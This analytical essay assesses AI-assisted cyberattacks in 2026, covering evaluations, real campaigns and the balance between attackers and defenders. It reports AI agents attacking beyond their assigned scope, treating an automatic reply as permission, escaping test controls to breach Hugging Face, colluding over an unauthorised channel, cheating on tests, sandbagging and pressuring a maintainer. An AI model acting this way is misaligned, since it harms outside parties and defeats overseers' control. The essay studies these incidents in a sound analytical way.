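### What ranges can reveal about defended networks

A range can show that a model is able to carry out a long attack from beginning to end, and can distinguish one model from another, as Zero Energy did very clearly. But AISI has not yet published a test that shows what happens when a competent security team is watching.

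Time is one reason why this matters. Suppose a security team has the same chance q of noticing and stopping an intruder in every hour. The chance that an attack lasting T hours escapes is

(1 − q)^T

If q, the defenders' chance of catching the intruder in any given hour, is 5 per cent, an attack of 42.6 hours escapes about 11 per cent of the time, one of 15.4 hours about 45 per cent, and one of 5.3 hours about 76 per cent. The 5 per cent is made up, and real defenders' chances would vary with the time of day and how much noise the intruder made. But the calculation shows that a faster model is harder to stop even if it is no better at hiding. AISI likewise writes that an attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection.

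AI models seem to have made little progress at evading detection. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on this, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100 per cent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a well-staffed organisation still has an advantage against AI attackers, though it comes from one company's tests. Developers may also not have tried hard to improve this skill, which has fewer innocent uses than finding bugs.

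But an attacker doesn't need to defeat good security teams if there are enough bad ones. Suppose a model could break into only one company in fifty, and each attempt cost $168, the median for a Zero Energy run. A criminal would spend about $8,400 per break-in, which is little compared with many ransoms. A test against one excellent network, even a realistic one, wouldn't reveal this risk. To estimate the proportion of ordinary organisations that a model could break into, testers would need to try a large sample of them, with their permission. AISI has said it will track how such AI-assisted testing performs on real systems.

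### Models that suspect a test

A simulated company has no real customers, and its emails and files can look artificial. Models increasingly detect that they are in a simulation, and how much this matters depends on whether the test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do.

In a test of ability, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model cannot fake success. If GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research zone 12 times, it was able to do so, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. But a model that suspects this might deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous, which is called sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it.

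Cheating can inflate scores. A model may get the flag through a mistake in the test without solving the intended problem, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found such behaviour in all its cyber evaluations. Zero Energy shows how hard it is to distinguish cheating from real hacking. The models exploited AISI's configuration error, which would look like a shortcut in a test with a planted route, but real companies also make configuration errors and attackers exploit them.

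Tests of what a model chooses to do are much harder to interpret. In September AISI put GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where it could attack software outside the scope of its assignment. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a software supply chain attack, which means it planted harmful code in a program that others would use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

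The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI said the main limitation of these results was the model's awareness of the simulation. A model that treats its environment as simulated may attack because no one would be harmed, which would make 29.2 per cent too high an estimate of how often it would attack in the real world. The figure would be too low if the model instead responds as if examiners are watching and behaves better than usual. AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and a test of this kind can support little more than that.

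The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can put the public at risk. Earlier in 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people, and AISI paused its most dangerous tests. As it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These precautions protect the public, but a lack of internet access is one more clue a model could use to recognize a test.

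## Who can use these abilities, and what harm has been done so far?

AISI switched off the safeguards before it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A real attacker has to get past the safeguards, steal the model, train one as good, or settle for a weaker open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

### How attackers get a model

The easiest way for an attacker to get access to these abilities is to open an account with an AI developer and lie about what it is for. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems, and many testers now use AI, so an attacker can pretend to be one, as the hackers in two of the cases below did. But customers leave traces, and the developer can close their accounts, so some attackers use other people's accounts instead. In autumn 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which attackers stole access keys to commercial models and used them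 to pay for the search for more keys, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

States can train their own models. The NCSC thought in 2025 that most groups below the top tier would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead. Even state-backed groups may prefer existing models. The Chinese state-backed hackers Anthropic caught that year were using an American model, although China has capable AI developers.

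Stealing a frontier model's weights, the file of trained parameters, would be the most dangerous way to get these abilities, because the developer could not cut off the thief's access or stop the thief from removing the model's safeguards. No investigator has publicly traced any of the attacks below to stolen weights.

Anyone willing to wait a few months can get similar abilities from an open-weight model without stealing a closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on single puzzles, but on cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was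 nearly seven months old. AISI is less confident in the range result because it has few ranges.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability:

r = 2^(L/d)

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months makes it r = 2^(L/d) times as long as that of the best open-weight models. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, r is 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag. So when the best closed models can manage hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, the best open-weight models can manage tasks that take 21 to 33 minutes. At the same rate, the older lag of six to ten months would make r 2.4 to 4.4. The formula assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and AISI did not claim that open-weight models would make the same jump after the usual lag.

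The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, since DeepSeek's model refused only occasionally and its refusals did not last.

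AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be available by roughly the summer of 2027. Real cases show that many attackers have already used other AI models.

### Spies and thieves

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and, over the next ten days, banned the accounts it found.

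The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. People picked the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a discovery. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks. This case doesn't establish that, because Anthropic describes these hackers as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The company named no victims, so outsiders cannot check its percentage estimate.

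Between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, another group used an AI agent to help break into six Mexican government bodies and stole data from some of them. The security company Trend Micro drew on leaked conversations for its account, which are more direct evidence than is available for most later cases.

The criminal zero-day that Google reported on 11 May 2026 did no known harm. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls it the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that Google believes AI helped develop. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computers. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. Google's researchers warned the tool's maker first, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026),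 and inferred AI's involvement from the way the code was written. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that they could not identify the model, though they did not think it was Google's own Gemini. The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says Google stopped the attack before it started, but Google says only that it "may have prevented" it.

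In August the Israeli security company Dream announced what it considered the first observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. Over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The hackers then targeted a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but the reports mention no damage there. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan.

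Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that hackers overseas had attacked government agencies in July, but said they had combined manual work with AI agents. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports the ministry's view that the agencies had "handled" the incident, which doesn't tell us what they lost. It also quotes Cris Thomas, of Semgrep, who pointed out that a person still had to choose the targets. The ministry's account is probably more reliable, because calling the attack "autonomous" makes Dream's discovery sound more impressive and Dream has not shared its data. Dream thought the attack was very likely linked to China because the operators wrote in simplified Chinese, but it did not accuse a particular group and could not tell which model the agents ran on.

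### ARTEX

In July 2026 a developer in China released ARTEX, free software for authorised security testing. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one. ARTEX then directs a team of agents through the stages of an attack. Criminals and spies were using it by August.

On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven framework for penetration testing that attackers have used to break into systems. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, and attackers with little expertise could run several break-ins at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that most of the attacks used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and did not visibly refuse requests presented as security testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but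 copies are still circulating. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it.

The best-documented harm was the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions in South Korea. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike thinks the culprit was probably a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX and Claude Code. CrowdStrike is only moderately confident that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. But if one person did steal customer data from several financial institutions this way, this is the clearest example so far of the weak form of Hogarth's claim.

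Two larger figures are less certain. The FBI also cited an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts, but IBTimes UK says they only tried to sign in to those accounts and that nobody has confirmed 2,250 breaches. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike as claiming that a Chinese group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. That would be several times more break-ins than in any other case here, but the claim needs better support than one brief mention.

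### Three governments in autumn 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected a cyberattack on 22 October and took several applications offline. It said nothing publicly until 19 November, when Politico broke the story. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calling the attack "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX.

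According to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026), Politico also reported that the attack lasted at least ten days and affected translation, expenses and payroll systems. Regnier would not confirm this. He said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller one.

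Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online pension and benefit services down on the evening of 26 November. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that some stayed offline for more than 48 hours and that the department put 600 extra staff on its helplines. Payments continued as normal, and the department had no evidence that it had lost customers' data. Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" pointed to AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not said which tools it means. The speed is reasonable evidence that the attack was automated, but hackers were automating attacks long before language models existed.

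Canada disclosed its own attack on 30 November, the day Burnham spoke. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that officials had seen unauthorised activity on government networks for several weeks and thought the attackers were using AI tools. They confirmed one breach, of an online system for export permits, which the foreign ministry restored three days after discovering the problem. Companies use the system to apply to export military and strategic goods, and it processed 5,724 applications in 2025, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. The applications would interest a foreign state, but the government has not said whether anyone took them. Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks* reports that the defence department was also a target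 and that Prime Minister Mark Carney called the attack a "national security threat".

None of the three governments has named an attacker, and Canada has not linked its case to the others. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that an ordinary hacker lacked. Attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Canada's government likewise said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known.

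A wider scare that autumn involved PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

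By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The precautions may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to use on ordinary websites than people feared. Attackers may also have used them without anyone noticing.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

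AI agents carried out perhaps the most skilful break-in of 2026 without a hostile person directing them. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit vulnerable software. The models had reduced safeguards, and controls were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got online anyway. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test.

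OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and got hold of credentials for the company's messaging platform. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Neither company found evidence that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets Hugging Face offers the public, according to a summary by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

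Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face also told the public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring detected anything unusual and four days before OpenAI connected that activity to the attack.

The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the marking to require more. The marking required only the right answer, so the break-in at Hugging Face gained them nothing.

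About 1,200 AI agents that should have worked separately communicated through an unauthorised channel over one week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a review by METR and the research group Redwood Research. Some agents declined to join in. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after another posted a message telling it to go ahead.

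OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It said its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also said that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

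This conclusion is convenient for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, but also embarrassing, because the company had monitoring of this kind and did not use it on these tests. Staff had seen agents getting online without permission as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Fortune (2026) points out that the outside reviewers could not say much about this because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

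AISI had its own incident that month. During a hacking test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes the behaviour harder to explain as playing along with an obvious simulation, though the model may not have believed what it was told. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

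In both incidents the testers had asked for hacking and had removed or reduced the safeguards, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model in ordinary use would attack someone. But models have now attacked real outsiders without a hostile user, which settles one part of the argument for Hogarth's claim.

### Measured against WannaCry

No publicly confirmed AI-assisted attack has come close to the scale of WannaCry, which struck more than 200,000 computers. The known harm is mainly stolen data and government services that were offline for days, in several cases because officials shut them down as a precaution. None of the attackers described above is known to have killed anyone, stopped hospital care or cut off power or water. The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

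The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) lists attacks on physical services in 2026 but does not mention AI in any of them. The hacks disabled freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets and affected American water treatment plants and the Los Angeles transit system. The article also reports that American flights were halted nationwide for several hours, which experts blamed on hurried attempts to patch newly found vulnerabilities.

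An attack can concern national security because of who carried it out or what it disrupted, not only because of its size. The 2025 espionage campaign succeeded against only a handful of targets, but it qualifies if Anthropic is right that a state was behind it. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would have qualified if it had stopped pension payments for long.

Most of these cases support the weak form of Hogarth's claim, that AI lets more people attack. The evidence for the strong form comes from Google's unused exploit, which needed a valid password to work, and from the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems without human guidance, to get test answers rather than to do damage. Someone who did want to damage a hospital's systems might use similar agents to find flaws, whereas WannaCry's makers had to rely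 on an exploit stolen from the NSA.

### Why the count is unreliable

The public record of AI-assisted espionage in 2026 is probably far from complete, because victims have good reasons to keep quiet and spies try to avoid being noticed. The Commission waited four weeks and spoke only after a journalist had the story, and a company with no duty to report might never disclose an attack. The NSA, for its part, kept its EternalBlue exploit secret for years.

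AI's part in an attack is also hard to prove. Investigators have inferred it from the speed of an attack, the style of some code, or files the attackers left behind. A developer can see misuse of its own models but not of its rivals', and nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in 2025. Because of this limit, companies that look hard for misuse and publish what they find can seem to have the most misuse.

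Other errors inflate the count. Amazon could not verify the successes that ARTEX agents recorded against systems it did not monitor, and agents sometimes overstate their results, as Claude did when the Chinese hackers used it. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet by early November, but some may belong to legitimate testers. Security companies have a reason to exaggerate the attacks they announce, because they sell protection against them. A victim might also rather blame new AI than an unpatched server.

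Even a complete list of attacks that used AI would not show how much harm AI had caused, because some attackers would have carried out their attacks without it. The NCSC found that the tools gave attackers no new abilities, which suggests that many could have done so, but the rise in attacks since September suggests that many would not have tried without AI.

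## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have also been using these models. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, up from about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits AI tools with most of the increase. A rise in AI-assisted attacks is therefore not enough to show that security has got worse overall.

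Scholars use the term "offence–defence balance" for whether a technology makes attacking or defending relatively cheaper and more effective. The idea comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces to win. Many people think that in hacking the attacker has the advantage instead. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI would change them. He concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, and that no single answer covers them all.

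### The case for attackers

A defender has to guard every way into a system, including accounts that people forgot to close, because an attacker needs only one. The attacker also chooses the target and the moment, and can tolerate failures. A criminal whose AI tool fails nine times in ten can try again, but a hospital can't use a defensive tool that locks doctors out of patient records one time in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that without standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt them, a difficulty attackers don't face.

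Patches also reveal the flaws they fix, as Anthropic's Linux experiment showed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found at least one operation that can now turn a new patch into a working attack without a person. Details of a flaw sometimes leak even before the patch is released, as happened with the PHP flaws in October and with a serious flaw in Java, which many business systems run on, in November. Hackaday reports that Java's makers released fixes on the afternoon the researchers went public.

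Some systems can't be patched quickly, or at all. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe power, water and health systems that must run continuously, leave little time for testing changes, and depend on old equipment. Lohn also points to hardware flaws, for which a software fix may not exist or may slow the machine down.

### The case for defenders

A software maker has the source code of its own product, which outsiders often lack. It can also search for flaws before release, when it can fix them without customers having to install a patch, and AI developers can give it their best models before anyone else gets them. Access to source code is less of an advantage for open-source software, which anyone can read, and OpenAI cites an estimate that such software underpins 70 to 90 per cent of modern software.

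Attackers need only one way into a network, but once they are inside, defenders gain some of the advantage because a single alarm may end the attack. Lohn notes that defenders can give their AI as much computing power and data as they like. An intruder's agent must either run on the victim's machines or exchange messages with a distant server, and both can give it away. Defenders can also disconnect a service they can't protect, although the public then has to do without it.

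The most ambitious argument that defenders gain more is that software contains a limited number of serious flaws, so defenders might eventually find nearly all of them.

### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Their model gives the number of flaws that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss:

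E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here N is the number of flaws in the system, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender can find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. If each side finds 100, the attacker can expect to have 90 that the defender missed. That number rises to 250 if each finds 500, but falls to 90 if each finds 900, and to zero if each finds all 1,000. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

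Garfinkel and Dafoe explicitly assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that more effort finds proportionally more flaws until none are left. In their model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the time it takes to write and install a patch.

In 2005 Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, questioned whether finding flaws did any good. He thought attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders found, so publishing and fixing them might not prevent many break-ins. In *Paper announcement*, which introduced an early version of *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, he wrote that his data could not rule out a constant rate of bug finding over long periods. One would expect a constant rate if the supply of bugs were practically endless.

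Rescorla's conclusion depends on flaws being so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one. This is the case in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where D is tiny compared with N, so the two papers are compatible. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found signs that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD does run down. When he later analyzed more data, he found that the decline starts later and is slower than he had first estimated.

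AI has made it so easy to search for security bugs that rediscovery may no longer be rare. Hackaday reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a security bug and another researcher then found it independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against Rescorla's assumption.

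Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when they and attackers find the same vulnerabilities. Defenders are best off with a stronger model than the attacker's, one that finds everything the attacker's model would find and more. This is the best argument for giving defenders new models early.

But overlap helps only if defenders fix what they find. Suppose each side finds 900 of the 1,000 flaws in the earlier example, but the defenders have fixed only 12 per cent of theirs, the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had patches by November. The attacker can then use about 800 flaws, compared with 90 if the defenders had fixed everything they found and 900 if they had never looked.

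The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is also doubtful. If developers add b serious flaws a year, and defenders remove a fraction r of the existing ones each year, the number of flaws settles at

N* = b / r

AI raises r, because it helps defenders find flaws, but it may also raise b. Lohn expects AI to produce more code, and more complex code, for defenders to protect. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10 per cent of its coding work. If AI doubled both b and r, software would end up with as many flaws as before.

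It could also reduce b. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says the company is starting to train its models to write "superhumanly secure code". He also expects models that are good at mathematics to prove that programs are free of certain flaws, which has been too laborious for people to do widely. The skill Hogarth feared may therefore also be the defenders' best hope, because a superhuman programmer could make fewer mistakes for attackers to find.

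Microsoft's figures do not yet suggest that its software is running out of flaws. Hackaday reports that the company fixed nearly 1,000 in its September release, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. If the number fell and stayed low while Microsoft searched as hard as before, that would be evidence that fewer flaws remained.

### The race after a patch

WannaCry used a flaw that already had a patch, and for flaws like that the contest is between the people installing the patch and the people writing the exploit. A simple model shows how AI could change it. Suppose the share of systems still unpatched t days after a fix comes out is

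U(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average number of days that a system waits for the patch. If τ is 30 days and attackers need 20 days to produce an exploit, 51 per cent of systems are still exposed when it arrives. If AI lets attackers produce the exploit in one day, 97 per cent are. To get back to 51 per cent, defenders would have to cut τ to 1.5 days. Exploit-writing has become twenty times faster, so patching must become twenty times faster too. These numbers are invented, but the proportion holds for any others, because only the ratio of t to τ matters.

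The share of systems exposed on the first day matters most if the attacker strikes everywhere at once, but an attacker who works through victims slowly benefits more from how long each system stays exposed. If the exploit arrives on day T, systems stay exposed for an average of τe^(−T/τ) days, counting those already patched as zero.

| Exploit arrives | Average wait for patch (τ) | Exposed on arrival | Average exposure after that |
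|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 51% | 15.4 days |
| Day 1 | 30 days | 97% | 29 days |
| Day 1 | 16.4 days | 94% | 15.4 days |
| Day 1 | 1.5 days | 51% | 0.8 days |

By this measure, defenders can undo the attackers' gain without even doubling their patching speed. The twentyfold figure is therefore a worst case. But AI agents let one attacker pursue many victims at once, which brings ordinary attacks closer to that worst case.

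The model leaves out attacks that begin before any patch exists. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group spent more than two months exploiting a zero-day in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, before a fix came out. Installing patches faster would not have helped the victims during that time.

It also assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch, which not everyone does. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

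The model is too pessimistic in other ways. Attackers ignore most flaws. Of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on CISA's list. Other defences may stop an exploit that reaches an unpatched machine, and a sensible organisation patches its most exposed machines first. But attackers may have ignored many flaws only because exploits took too much skilled work to write, and AI reduces that work.

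### What defenders have done

The companies with the strongest models have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. One early partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them as high or critical severity.

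Repairs have gone fastest where a company owns the code. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its new scanning product had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In open-source software, it said, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The true average is probably longer, because this figure leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched.

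On 22 May, Anthropic's public tally listed patches for 97 of 1,596 reported open-source flaws, or 6 per cent (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By November it listed 629 patches, and the share had doubled. But Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which covers almost the same number of reported flaws, marks only 217 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain some of the gap.

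False alarms add to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic now sends some maintainers unverified reports in bulk, at their request, because its own reviewers can't keep up.

OpenAI has also restricted its strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders. Brockman calls the time before attackers catch up the "defender's window", and in August 2026 he published ten steps for organisations to take while it lasts. He wants them to give their security teams AI agents, test internet-facing systems first, work through old lists of known flaws, and check new code before it goes into use, with people still reviewing important changes. When he had a publicly available model examine his personal website, it found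 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

A personal website is much easier to repair than a hospital network, where a wrong change could interrupt treatment. Defenders' head start is also short. AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, most of the open-source flaws it had reported remained unpatched. Thousands of flaws can be found in that time, but volunteers apparently need longer to fix them. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI says in *The defender's window is closing* that it is also building an automated system to continuously find and fix flaws in its own software.

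As well as finding flaws, AI can write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to do so. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, even lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This speeds up writing and releasing patches, but Lohn notes that installing a patch has often taken much longer than writing one, partly because a bad update can bring systems down.

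In April, for example, Microsoft released an update that could make the servers managing a network's logins restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and the company had to issue emergency repairs. Lohn therefore expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them faster. This seems right, especially now that administrators receive so many updates. Oracle, a large maker of business software, has moved from quarterly to monthly security releases.

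The American government has responded by setting deadlines for fixing flaws. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. They have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires its suppliers to comply with matching rules by the same date.

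CISA's approach makes sense because it also identifies which flaws can wait. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1 per cent of flaws had a three-day deadline, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The legal commentary *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* adds that the deadline assumes a patch or another remedy already exists.

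Three days may also be too slow for the fastest attackers. An agency that patched at a steady pace and finished exactly on time would still have two-thirds of its systems exposed after one day. That is much better than the 97 per cent in the example above, and none of its systems would be exposed after day three.

### Will a safer world follow a dangerous transition?

Anthropic expects AI to favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run. In what it calls an interim period, people will find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. Later, developers will use AI to remove flaws before release, and hacking will become much rarer. The company hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, describes the same argument but expects models like Mythos to spread widely before all critical software is patched. CSIS likewise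 predicts "severe vulnerability" until defenders make full use of AI.

The evidence so far fits the first half of this prediction: AI has found a very large number of flaws, maintainers have fallen behind, and attacks have become faster. The second half is still a forecast. If it is right, serious flaws should become harder to find in old code even with better models, new code should contain fewer of them, and users should install patches sooner after release. The patching figures were getting worse in 2025, and it is too early to judge the other two predictions.

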